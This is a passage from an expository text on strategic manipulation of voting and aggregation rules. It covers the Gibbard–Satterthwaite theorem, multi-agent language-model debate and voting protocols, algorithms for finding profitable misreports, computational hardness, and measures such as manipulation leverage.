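6. Does the protocol reach one result, without chance or payment? Gibbard treated chance separately, in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978). Payments limit the possible rankings, because "A at a price of 5" and "A at a price of 3" are different results and no agent prefers to pay more. Something similar happens when the result is a division of tasks or goods and each agent cares only about its own share.

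7. Can any agent force every result? Look at the tie-breaks and at what happens when the agents fail to decide. A veto is not enough, because it lets an agent block a result without choosing what replaces it.

The theorem covers a protocol if the agents have private, conflicting objectives and may rank the possible results in any order, and if the protocol selects one of three or more results without using chance or payments. Unless one agent can force whichever result it wants, some agent must sometimes predict what the others will do in order to act well.

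If one agent can force any result, the theorem allows a straightforward protocol but does not guarantee one. Suppose Cost may either name a supplier, which then wins, or abstain, in which case Security and Speed choose by Borda. Cost is a dictator because it can make any supplier win. But Security can still gain by misreporting when Cost abstains. If Security ranks the suppliers A, B, C and Speed ranks them B, C, A, honest reports elect B by three points to two for A. If Security instead reports A, C, B, all three suppliers tie and A wins on the tie-break.

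### Language models that vote, seek consensus or defer to a judge

In *multi-agent debate*, language-model agents propose answers to a question, criticise one another's reasoning over several rounds and settle on a final answer. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies describing 151 such systems. The debaters decide collectively in 52.3% of the systems, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Of the 97 systems with a definite method for reaching the final answer, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% require consensus.

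The theorem matters little for most of these systems, because their agents are designed to have objectives that don't conflict. Motger and colleagues included only debates in which the agents work together on the same task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) prompts each voting agent to pick the best solution to a shared task.

Such groups can still make bad decisions for other reasons. *L-MAD* (2026) compared debate formats for legal reasoning and found that consensus generally did better than voting when the models had 30 billion parameters or more. With models of about 8 billion parameters, voting did significantly better, because agents that had to agree often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. A strategyproof rule would not fix this, since the agents weren't trying to gain anything by agreeing.

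Objectives are more likely to conflict when the agents have different owners. Nokia gives the example of robots from several firms that share a warehouse and must decide where to put an obstacle. Vehicles in a convoy may also disagree about speed, because their fuel costs and the urgency of their deliveries differ. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) discusses A2A, a standard introduced by Google that lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. The paper points out that these agents may represent competing parties, while the standard covers only how they communicate. Whether agents can gain by acting strategically therefore depends on the decision procedure that a designer builds on top of A2A.

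*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes several procedures in enough detail to check. "Simple voting" is plurality, and "ranked voting" adds up the positions in each agent's ranking, as Borda does. After a tie, the agents talk for another round and vote again. If they are still undecided at the round limit, the first agent's solution wins. Suppose Cost is the first agent, proposes A, and nobody changes its vote between rounds. The fallback then works like a tie-break in favour of A, so both manipulations from the supplier example still succeed. Speed can get B under plurality, and Cost can get A under Borda.

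Kaesberg also includes approval voting, in which each agent lists the solutions it finds acceptable and the one with the most approvals wins. An agent that ranks A, B, C can approve A alone or both A and B without lying in either case, but neither ballot is always best. With ties going to the earlier letter, Cost faces this choice:

| Security approves | Speed approves | If Cost approves A | If Cost approves A and B |
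|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A wins | B wins |
| B, C | C | C wins | B wins |

Under consensus, the agents keep talking until enough of them agree, which in Kaesberg's versions means 50%, 66% or all of them. Suppose the company requires unanimity and buys from C if the agents haven't agreed by a deadline. All three rank C last, but Cost prefers A and Security prefers B. Cost should hold out for A if the others will give way, and settle for B if they won't. Cost makes no false statement by refusing to agree, but how long it should refuse depends on what the others will do.

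How the theorem applies to a protocol with a judge depends on whether the judge has aims of its own. A judge that cares which supplier wins, and may choose any of them, is a dictator. It has no reason to misstate its preferences, but it may rely on information from the debaters, who have a strong incentive to slant it. If the judge only applies fixed criteria, it is part of the protocol and the debaters are the agents. If there are three possible verdicts and no debater can secure whichever one it wants, some debater's best argument will depend on what the others argue. For instance, Speed might do better to argue for B if it expects the case for C to fail.

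Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same debate. The 1973 theorem therefore doesn't cover the protocol, but debaters facing a slightly unpredictable judge still have much the same reasons to adapt their arguments.

Motger and colleagues also describe hybrid systems, which make up 4.0% of the total and usually call in a judge only if the agents tie or fail to agree. If the agents have conflicting aims, an agent that expects the judge to side with it has a reason to block agreement. If a committee of judges votes on the verdict, the same questions apply to the judges.

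Whether agents misreport when it would benefit them, and report truthfully when it wouldn't, is an empirical question. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. One model bid exactly its true value in all 30 trials, while another did so in only one, though it usually came close. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit voting rules at profiles where a misreport would benefit them.

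### Linked yes-or-no judgments

Some groups have to settle several connected questions instead of choosing from a list. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) considers a university committee that must grant a candidate tenure if and only if it judges the candidate good at both teaching and research.

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
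| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's answers are consistent. Under *premise-based voting*, the committee votes on teaching and research and uses the results to decide tenure, so the candidate gets tenure. Member 3 can prevent this by voting No on research. If the committee votes only on tenure, the candidate doesn't get it and nobody has a reason to lie, but the committee has no collective view on teaching or research.

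The list of questions can be applied by counting each consistent set of answers as one result. There are four, which meets the theorem's requirement of at least three. Whether the theorem applies also depends on how members may rank these results, and their judgments alone don't determine their rankings. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon emissions cause warming but wants the group to deny it, because a tax depends on the group's verdict. If members may hold any ranking of the four results, Gibbard's theorem applies directly to premise-based voting.

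If the members care only about tenure, just two results matter to them, and each member has a dominant strategy under premise-based voting, though it may not be honest. Those who favour tenure vote Yes on both premises, and those who oppose it vote No on both. Members 2 and 3 therefore vote No twice and the candidate is refused, just as in a direct vote on tenure. Dietrich and List show that the two methods always produce the same decision in equilibrium when members care only about the outcome. However, the premise votes would record the candidate as bad at both teaching and research, although two of the three members think the candidate is good at teaching and two think the candidate is good at research.

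Members may instead want the group's answers to match their own. In *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations*, Dokow and Falik (2012) distinguish three kinds of manipulation for this case. In a *partial* manipulation, a false report gains agreement on at least one question, even if it loses agreement on others. A *Hamming* manipulation increases the number of questions on which the group agrees with the member. A *full* manipulation gains agreement on at least one question without losing it on any. When member 3 votes No on research, it gains agreement on tenure but loses it on research, so the manipulation is only partial.

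Dietrich and List's main impossibility result concerns partial manipulation. It applies when every question is connected to every other by a chain of logical implications, as in the tenure case. Suppose a rule accepts every consistent set of judgments, always returns complete and consistent answers, and can answer each open question either way. If no member can make the group's answer to any question match their own by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship.

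The weaker standards are easier to meet. Dokow and Falik show that, for any set of linked questions, some rule without a dictator prevents both Hamming and full manipulation. They also construct rules that prevent full manipulation and treat all members alike. Premise-based voting already prevents Hamming manipulation in the tenure case, because a member who changes the group's answer on a premise loses one match and can gain at most one, on tenure. If many conclusions depend on the same premise, a member who lies about it can gain more matches than they lose. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) uses this effect to prove that manipulating premise-based voting is computationally intractable in general.

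The same difficulty arises when the answers are numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), whose examples include combining the inputs of several AI agents, compares averages with medians. An expert who thinks the average estimate is too low can raise it by exaggerating. This doesn't work with the median, because raising an estimate that is already above the median doesn't change the median. But if the group estimates several linked quantities, the medians may contradict each other. In the paper's example, three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers and total output.

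| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | Total output (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 2,756 billion, not 2,900 billion. For problems with constraints linking three or more quantities, Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid both inconsistency and manipulation if it also accepts all consistent estimates, treats the experts alike and is neutral between any two sets of estimates that divide the group. The panel could restore consistency by taking medians for the first two columns and calculating the third. But expert 1, who believes total output is 2,900 billion, could then report 27.3 million workers instead of 25 million. That number would become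 the median, raising the panel's figure for total output from 2,756 billion to about 2,894 billion.

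## How to find a misreport that pays

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that some agent can manipulate a rule such as Borda, but it doesn't identify the agent, the profile or the false report. A designer who wants to find them and an agent that wants to exploit the rule have to do the same search, so its difficulty matters to both.

### Trying every report

The simplest method is to fix the other agents' reports and try every report the remaining agent could submit. With m options there are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), so three suppliers can be ranked in six ways. In the table, Security and Speed report honestly under Borda while Cost tries all six rankings.

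| Cost reports | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner | Value to Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 3 | 4 | 2 | B | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 3 | 3 | A | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 5 | 2 | B | 6 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 5 | 3 | B | 6 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 4 | C | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 4 | B | 6 |

Only one of Cost's five possible false reports gets it a better outcome. Three leave the outcome unchanged, and one gives Cost its worst outcome. Security already gets its favourite, and Speed cannot make C win whatever it reports, so only Cost can gain by misreporting at this profile.

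*Instant runoff*, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, does better here. The option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choices, until one option remains. If the later letter drops out when options tie, C is eliminated first, Speed's vote passes to B, and B wins. None of the fifteen possible false reports, five for each agent, would get the agent making it an outcome it prefers. But one profile is little evidence about the rule in general. If Cost's true ranking were A, C, B, honest reports would still elect B, now Cost's last choice, and Cost could get C instead by putting it first.

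To prove that a rule can't be manipulated, a tester has to repeat the search at every profile. For three agents and three suppliers, this takes 216 × 15 = 3,240 comparisons, which a computer finishes at once. Five agents and five options produce about 25 billion profiles, so most testers will draw a sample, which can reveal a manipulation but can't prove that none exists.

The same method works for protocols that don't use rankings, as long as the tester can list the possible actions. For example, an approval ballot on three options can be filled in eight ways. In a protocol with several rounds, the tester fixes the other agents' plans and tries every sequence of moves open to the remaining agent. If agents argue in free text before a judge, the tester can't list every possible argument and can only try those that somebody has thought of.

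### An exact test for language models

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* uses exhaustive search to test whether a language model can find a profitable misreport. The model plays one of five voters. It receives its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and returns a ballot. A program called the oracle has already computed the winner for every ballot the model could submit, so scoring the model's choice doesn't require judging its reasoning or guessing its intentions.

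The benchmark covers plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. Under Copeland's rule, an option scores a point for each rival it beats in a majority vote and half a point for each tie. For each combination of rule and number of options (three, four or five), the benchmark includes 20 elections that the model's voter can manipulate and 20 that it cannot, for a total of 600. Each election comes with four versions of the instructions. One tells the model to vote sincerely, another tells it to get the best winner it can, a third reminds it that honest voting is important, and the fourth casts it as an expert on voting theory.

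The benchmark includes elections without a profitable misreport because a model that submits false ballots indiscriminately will sometimes submit one that works. If every election in the test were manipulable, those lucky successes would look like strategy. The benchmark therefore reports several rates, with three simple policies for comparison.

| Measure | Always honest | Random valid ballot | Oracle |
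|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: a false ballot gets a better winner | 0% | 22.01% | 100% |
| Optimal: the ballot gets the best winner possible | 0% | 20.76% | 100% |
| Near miss: a false ballot gains nothing, though another would | 0% | 70.75% | 0% |
| False manipulation: a false ballot where none could pay | 0% | 92.76% | 0% |

Random ballots succeed in 29.93% of the manipulable elections under instant runoff but only 12.81% under Borda, where a misreport usually has to be more exact to benefit the voter. The rate at which a model finds successful misreports therefore means little until we subtract the random-ballot rate under the same rule.

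The measure of false manipulation counts every ballot that differs from the honest one, including those that cannot change the outcome. Under plurality with five options, a voter can misreport the order of the four options below its favourite in 23 ways, none of which affects the result. A model that carelessly miscopies its lower preferences would therefore look like a failed manipulator. Anyone adapting the benchmark should count these harmless differences separately.

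The paper reports results only for these baselines, not for language models. The planned run, with four models and all four sets of instructions, would produce 9,600 responses. Until someone publishes such results, the benchmark is useful as a template for testing a protocol but provides no evidence about how models vote.

### A faster method for many rules

Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since ten options already have 3,628,800 rankings. For many rules, an agent who knows the other reports can instead use a short procedure from *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) to decide whether it can make a particular option win. The procedure is a *greedy* algorithm, meaning that it fills the places in the ranking one at a time and never goes back.

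1. Put the target option at the top of the ranking.
2. Find a remaining option that can take the next place without preventing the target from winning, and put it there.
3. Repeat until the ranking is complete. If at some point no remaining option fits, stop, because no report can make the target win.

Suppose Cost wants A to win under Borda. The other two reports give A one point, B three and C two, so A has three once Cost puts it first. If Cost put B second, B would win with four points. Cost therefore puts C second and B last, which leaves all three options with three points, and A wins the tie. The procedure has found A, C, B, the manipulation from the table, without trying all six rankings. To find its best possible result, an agent repeats this for each option it prefers to the honest winner.

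The procedure works for any rule that gives each option a score and elects the option with the highest score, provided that an option X's score never falls when an agent changes its ranking but keeps every option that was below X below it. X's score therefore depends only on which options the agent ranks below it, not on their order, so the procedure can check an option's score before it has filled the remaining places.

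The procedure gets stuck only when no ranking would make the target win. Suppose instead that it gets stuck even though some ranking P would make the target win. Let U be the unplaced option that P ranks highest. If U took the next free place, only the other unplaced options would be below it, and P ranks all of those below U too. U's score would therefore be no higher than under P. The target's score would be no lower than under P, because the target is at the top. Since the target beats U under P, it would still beat U here, so the procedure could have placed U, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

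Plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule all meet the conditions. So does *maximin*, which scores each option by the smallest number of agents who prefer it in any one-on-one comparison with a rival, and elects the option with the highest score. Any weighted sum of such scores also meets the conditions, so a designer can't avoid them by combining scores into a more complicated formula. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of one third of the Borda score plus one fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the maximin score.

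### Rules that are hard to manipulate

Bartholdi and colleagues looked for a rule that would defeat this procedure and found *second-order Copeland*, which breaks a tie between Copeland scores by adding up the scores of the rivals that each tied option has beaten. Chess federations have used versions of it to rank players in tournaments. Under this rule, the order of options near the bottom of a ranking can change the score of an option at the top. For example, if the target has beaten X, the agent helps the target by helping X beat a third option, but this may help other options that have beaten X just as much.

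Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the manipulator's problem under this rule is *NP-complete*. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would therefore provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

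The proof encodes a logic puzzle as an election. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause, such as "X or Y or not Z", holds. In the election, each clause is an option tied with the target on Copeland score, and each letter is a pair of options, "X" and "not X", that are tied with each other. The manipulator's ranking decides which member of each pair wins, and the loser counts as true. A clause option beats the three options that make up its clause, and it catches up with the target only if all three win their pairs, which means that every part of the clause is false. The target therefore wins outright exactly when the manipulator's ranking solves the puzzle. With n letters, there are 2^n possible combinations of true and false.

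John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that instant runoff is also NP-hard to manipulate. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) explains the construction. The target starts one vote ahead of its main rival, but the supporters of many minor candidates have the rival as their next choice. If any of these minor candidates is eliminated too soon, the rival overtakes the target. The manipulator can save them only by steering earlier eliminations, each of which sends extra votes to a set of three of them. It must choose a fixed number of these sets that together include every minor candidate once, which is a known NP-complete problem.

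### Why hardness protects little

These proofs apply only when the number of options can grow without limit. As Bartholdi and colleagues themselves point out, if a protocol has only a few options and its winner is easy to compute, an agent can try every ranking, however intricate the rule. When a company chooses among five suppliers, for example, an agent has 120 rankings to check.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method solves every instance, but most of the instances that agents meet could still be easy. Bartholdi and colleagues concede this and reply that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same limitation, since it proves only that manipulable profiles exist. That is a fair comparison of the two theorems, but a designer who relies on hardness for protection needs hard instances to be common, and the proof gives no reason to expect that.

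They also said that effective shortcuts would make their idea less useful in practice, and other researchers have since found some. Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm for instant runoff that finds every option a single agent can make win, in time that grows roughly as 1.62^m for m options. Walsh found that it often ran quickly even with hundreds of options. The table compares its growth with that of the other two methods.

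| Options (m) | Rankings in an exhaustive search | Most placements the greedy procedure tries for one target | 1.62^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 45 | 124 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 190 | about 15,500 |

Designers can deliberately make a rule harder to manipulate, for instance by adding a preliminary round that pairs off the options and eliminates the loser of each pair. Details as small as tie-breaking can have the same effect. Conitzer and Walsh report that Copeland's rule and maximin become NP-hard to manipulate if a lottery decides between tied winners and the agent wants to maximise its expected value. But these are still worst-case results, and the added hardness makes the rule equally hard for its designer to test.

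### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some claims about hardness rest on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that solving the logic puzzle above, with three parts to each clause, takes time exponential in the number of letters. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the model's algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which grows more slowly than any true exponential.

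Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that if the refutation holds, every lower bound on running time that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) rests on a false premise. Any defense of a voting rule that relies on ETH to show that manipulation takes exponential time would then fail. Manipulation might still take exponential time, but showing this would require a new proof.

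The results on second-order Copeland and instant runoff are unaffected, because they translate other problems into the manipulator's problem without relying on the hypothesis. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The algorithm is also of no practical use to manipulators. Szeider calculates that it is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

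### What the manipulator has to know

Every method so far assumes that the agent sees the other reports before it submits its own. This is sensible for a cautious designer, but agents often know less. They may have only a straw poll, or know only which option is ahead. Such an agent can still search by trying each report against all the profiles that fit what it knows.

An agent's knowledge can matter more than its computing power. Suppose Cost is considering its usual false report, A, C, B, under Borda. In one case, it has learned that majorities prefer B to A, A to C and B to C. In the other, it has learned only that each supplier has one first-place ranking.

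| What Cost knows | Possible reports of the other two | Winner if Cost is honest | Winner if Cost reports A, C, B | Change for Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority results | B, A, C and B, A, C | B | A | +4 |
| Majority results | B, A, C and B, C, A | B | B | 0 |
| Majority results | B, A, C and C, B, A | B | A | +4 |
| First places | B, A, C and C, A, B | A | A | 0 |
| First places | B, A, C and C, B, A | B | A | +4 |
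| First places | B, C, A and C, A, B | A | C | −10 |
| First places | B, C, A and C, B, A | B | C | −6 |

If Cost knows the majority results, the false report can only help. If it knows only the first places and considers the four cases equally likely, the same report loses 3 on average.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2025), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit studied this on a much larger scale. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received one voter's value for each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the election, then chose a ranking to submit. They measured how much the voter gained from that ranking over an honest ballot, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. They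 compared the networks with an ideal manipulator that saw every ballot.

Three of the six kinds of information were the number of first places for each candidate, the order of the candidates by first places, and the honest winners. The other three described the majority results between pairs of candidates, giving either the exact margins, the order of the margins by size, or only the winner of each pair. With only the winner of each pair, large networks could gain from misreporting under all eight methods in two of the three models that the researchers used to generate elections. For most methods, the exact margins added little. First places were much less useful, and in elections with six candidates they allowed clear gains only under plurality.

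Borda was among the easiest methods to exploit, and even fairly small networks learned to do it. Instant runoff was hard to exploit with limited information, although the ideal manipulator did quite well against it. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable methods overall. *Minimax* elects the candidate whose worst defeat in a pairwise majority vote is the smallest. *Split Cycle* discards the narrowest victory in each cycle (where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and elects whoever is left without a defeat. In the third model, where voters and candidates are placed on a two-dimensional map and voters prefer candidates close to them, even the best networks couldn't gain by misreporting under either method.

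These results don't match computational hardness. The greedy procedure can easily manipulate minimax, also called maximin, when the agent knows the other reports and ties are broken in a fixed order. Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet the networks learned to profit from misreporting under it in the two models where they could exploit everything else. So for a small group of agents, the information a protocol reveals before the vote is probably a better guide to the risk of manipulation than the complexity class of its rule.

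The networks are a rather weak adversary, however, since they may fail to learn a profitable policy even when one exists. Holliday and colleagues mention that, for simple kinds of information, one could instead generate many random elections, keep those that match what the agent knows, and see which report does best on average. An agent that can write and run programs could do this itself. Their study also assumes that everyone else votes honestly, so it leaves open what happens when all voters act strategically.

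### Misreports that cannot backfire

An agent may know everyone's true ranking and still not know who else will misreport. *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2008) considers an agent that shares its ranking with several others, all with the same reason to submit the same false report. If they cannot coordinate, the number who misreport may be too large or too small to benefit them.

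One example has 23 voters and two rounds. In the first round each voter names one option, and the top two go into a runoff.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 |
| B, A, C | 7 |
| C, B, A | 6 |

If everyone votes honestly, A and B reach the runoff and B wins by 13 votes to 10. The four voters who rank A, B, C would rather A faced C in the runoff. If two of them vote for C in the first round, A and C reach the runoff and A wins by 17 to 6. But if all four vote for C, A is eliminated and C, their last choice, beats B by 12 to 11. Slinko and White call this *overshooting*.

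The opposite problem is *undershooting*, where too few voters misreport. In a Borda election with 41 voters and five options, ten voters rank D, A, B, E, C, and B wins if everyone votes honestly. If at least eight of the ten report A, D, E, B, C instead, A, their second choice, wins. If only two to six do so, they take enough points from B that C, their last choice, wins.

A false report is *safe* if it can get the agent a better result than honesty and never a worse one, however many like-minded agents join in. An agent whose last choice is about to win cannot get a worse result, so any misreport that might help it is safe. Speed is in this position under plurality, because honest votes elect A, its last choice. Slinko and White proved that, as with manipulation itself, some agent has a safe misreport at some profile whenever a decision rule is onto, has at least three options and has no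 dictator.

The Borda election with 41 voters shows roughly why. Suppose four of the ten voters really ranked the options A, D, E, B, C. Honest reports would then elect C, the last choice of the other six. Those six could report A, D, E, B, C without any risk, and if at least four of them did, A would win. The misreport that risked undershooting at the original profile is therefore safe at this one. Slinko and White use a general version of this step in their proof and deal with overshooting separately.

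For some rules, an agent can quickly find a misreport that benefits it. Conitzer and Walsh cite polynomial-time algorithms for Borda and for *k-approval*, where each voter gives one point to each of its top k options.

But "safe" covers only the agents that share the manipulator's ranking. In the supplier example, no other agent ranks the suppliers as Cost does, so Cost's report of A, C, B under Borda is safe by definition. That report still gives Cost its last choice if Security takes its earlier precaution of reporting B, C, A.

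## How to compare rules by how much they reward misreporting

Agents can manipulate almost every rule that a designer would seriously consider for three or more options, so a designer choosing between Borda, plurality and instant runoff also needs to know how much each one rewards misreporting. One approach counts the profiles at which some agent can gain by lying. A newer approach compares the power of a lie with the power of extra honest votes. Borda does badly by the first measure but very well by the second.

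### Counting manipulable profiles

Three agents ranking three suppliers can produce only 216 profiles, few enough to check them all. Ties go to the supplier with the earlier letter, so when suppliers tie for elimination under instant runoff, the one with the later letter is eliminated.

| Rule | Profiles at which some agent can gain | Chance that a random report pays |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 24 (11%) | 1.2% |
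| Plurality | 36 (17%) | 2.5% |
| Borda | 51 (24%) | 1.5% |

The last column shows how often an agent would gain by reporting a given ranking when the profile, the agent and the ranking are all drawn at random. Borda gives agents the most opportunities to gain by misreporting, but only one of the six rankings works in each case, compared with two under the other rules. A random report is therefore less likely to benefit the agent under Borda than under plurality.

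Counting every manipulable profile is impossible for larger groups, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one exists. A designer could still hope for a good rule whose manipulable profiles are so rare that no agent ever encounters one.

Several mathematicians have tested this hope by proving quantitative versions of the theorem. They measure the *distance* between two rules as the share of profiles at which the rules pick different winners. The earlier rule that follows Cost's first choice at all but one profile is at distance 1/216 from Cost's dictatorship, and agents can manipulate it at only five profiles. Any general lower bound on manipulability must therefore be small for rules this close to a dictatorship. Plurality is much further away, since turning it into Cost's dictatorship means changing the winner at 80 of the 216 profiles, and stopping C from ever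 winning means changing it at 56.

In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied rules with n agents and three options that are at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule under which only two options can win. They proved that under such a rule, a random report by a random agent gives that agent a better outcome than a truthful report with probability at least Cε^6/n, where C is a positive constant that is the same for all rules. For plurality in the supplier example, ε is 56/216, or about 0.26.

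Friedgut and colleagues use Arrow's theorem in their proof. Suppose an agent moves C down its ranking without changing the order of A and B, and the winner changes from A to another option. As in the proof that strategyproof rules are monotonic, either an agent with the old ranking gains by reporting the new one, or an agent with the new ranking gains by reporting the old one. So if profitable lies are rare, where agents rank C rarely affects the choice between A and B, which is close to Arrow's independence condition. They use this to build a group ranking that almost never has a cycle. By a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, such a ranking must be close to a dictatorship or to one that always puts the same option at the top or bottom.

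*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the result to four or more options, but only for *neutral* rules, which treat all options alike. This excludes many ordinary rules because of how they break ties. Suppose Cost ranks A, B, C, Security ranks B, C, A and Speed ranks C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, but each now belongs to a different agent. A neutral rule must then change the winner, while an anonymous rule, which ignores who submitted each ranking, must keep it, so no rule for three agents and three options can be both. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed the restriction. In this version, ε is the distance from the nearest strategyproof rule.

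| Result | Rules covered | Share of manipulable profiles is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three options | Cε^6/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Four or more options, neutral | ε^2/(10^4 n^3 m^30) |
| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more options | ε^15/(10^39 n^67 m^166) |

Here m is the number of options. All three bounds are polynomial, meaning that they shrink no faster than a fixed power of n and m. So for any rule that stays at least a fixed distance from the strategyproof ones, the share of manipulable profiles cannot keep halving indefinitely with each new agent, which would soon make it negligible. Some decline is unavoidable, because under plurality a single vote matters only when the leaders are nearly tied. Friedgut and colleagues note that any one voter can manipulate plurality at a share of profiles that falls roughly as 1/√n.

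The results also weaken the case for relying on computational hardness. Isaksson and colleagues considered an agent that picks four neighbouring options in its true ranking and shuffles them at random, which takes no clever algorithm. Averaged over profiles and agents, this gives the agent an outcome it prefers with probability at least ε^2/(10^9 n^4 m^34). But Friedgut and colleagues point out that a few agents might have all the opportunities to manipulate while most have none.

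### What the bounds are worth in practice

The bounds are far too small to help compare rules. For three agents and three options, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is less than 10^−150, however large ε is, while the true share under plurality is one in six. With three options, their bound improves on the original theorem's guarantee of one manipulable profile only when there are more than about 370 agents. Mossel and Rácz acknowledge that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. Friedgut and colleagues describe their constant C as extremely low. They also offer a version with a constant of about 10^−8, but that bound shrinks much faster as the number of agents grows.

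All three results also assume that every profile is equally likely. Theorems like these need some assumption about likelihood, because under any rule the agents' preferences might always form a profile that nobody can manipulate. Real agents' rankings are usually related to one another, which can greatly change the number of manipulable profiles. Suppose that no agent truly ranks B last, but agents can still submit any of the six rankings. Of the 64 remaining profiles, 18 are manipulable under Borda, 12 under plurality and none under instant runoff.

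A designer comparing rules by how often they can be manipulated should therefore count or sample profiles that the agents are likely to have. The quantitative theorems give reason to doubt that any rule will eliminate manipulation, but they don't establish how often a particular rule can be manipulated on those profiles.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that compares an agent that lies with one that votes honestly but has extra copies of its vote. The measure needs no assumption about which profiles are likely or how strongly agents prefer one option to another.

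For a group of n agents, a rule's *manipulation leverage* is the smallest number k such that, at every profile, adding k or more copies of any agent's honest report gets that agent a result at least as good as its best lie would in the original group. A strategyproof rule has leverage 0, because an honest report already does as well as any lie. If no number of copies is always enough, the leverage is infinite.

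In the supplier example under Borda, Cost's lie changes the winner from B to A. If a second honest Cost joined instead, A would have 5 points, B 5 and C 2, and A would win the tie. The lie is therefore worth one extra vote to Cost. Speed's lie under plurality, which makes B win, is also worth no more than one extra vote, because a second honest Speed would give C two votes and the contract, and Speed prefers C to B.

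Berker and colleagues show with a four-candidate election how far apart two rules can be. Here it is with 21 agents.

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the manipulator) | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | C, D, A, B |
| 9 | D, C, B, A |

Honest reports elect D, the manipulator's last choice, under both Borda and instant runoff. If the manipulator instead reports C, A, B, D, then C wins under both. Under Borda, D leads C by 45 points to 44 when everyone is honest. Each added copy of the manipulator's honest vote gives C one point and D none, so one copy produces a tie and two make C the outright winner. Under instant runoff, A still drops out first and D still wins after three copies are added. With more copies, the result depends on how the rule breaks the tie between B and C. The manipulator needs 20 copies to guarantee a result as good as the one it gets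 by lying, because its honest ranking then makes up 21 of the 41 reports.

The definition requires "k or more" copies because extra honest votes can make the outcome worse for the agent. In another of the paper's examples, 27 agents choose among five options by instant runoff, and one agent can make its third choice win by lying. If it instead cast two to six honest copies of its vote, its second choice would win, but with eight to eighteen copies, its last choice would win. With twenty or more, its favourite would win.

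| Rule | Manipulation leverage with n agents and m options |
|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up |
| Maximin | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 |

One way to compare rules is to count how many honest copies of an agent it would take to get a result as good for that agent as its best lie. With 101 agents and five options, this number can reach 100 under instant runoff and 50 under plurality, but it never exceeds 3 under Borda.

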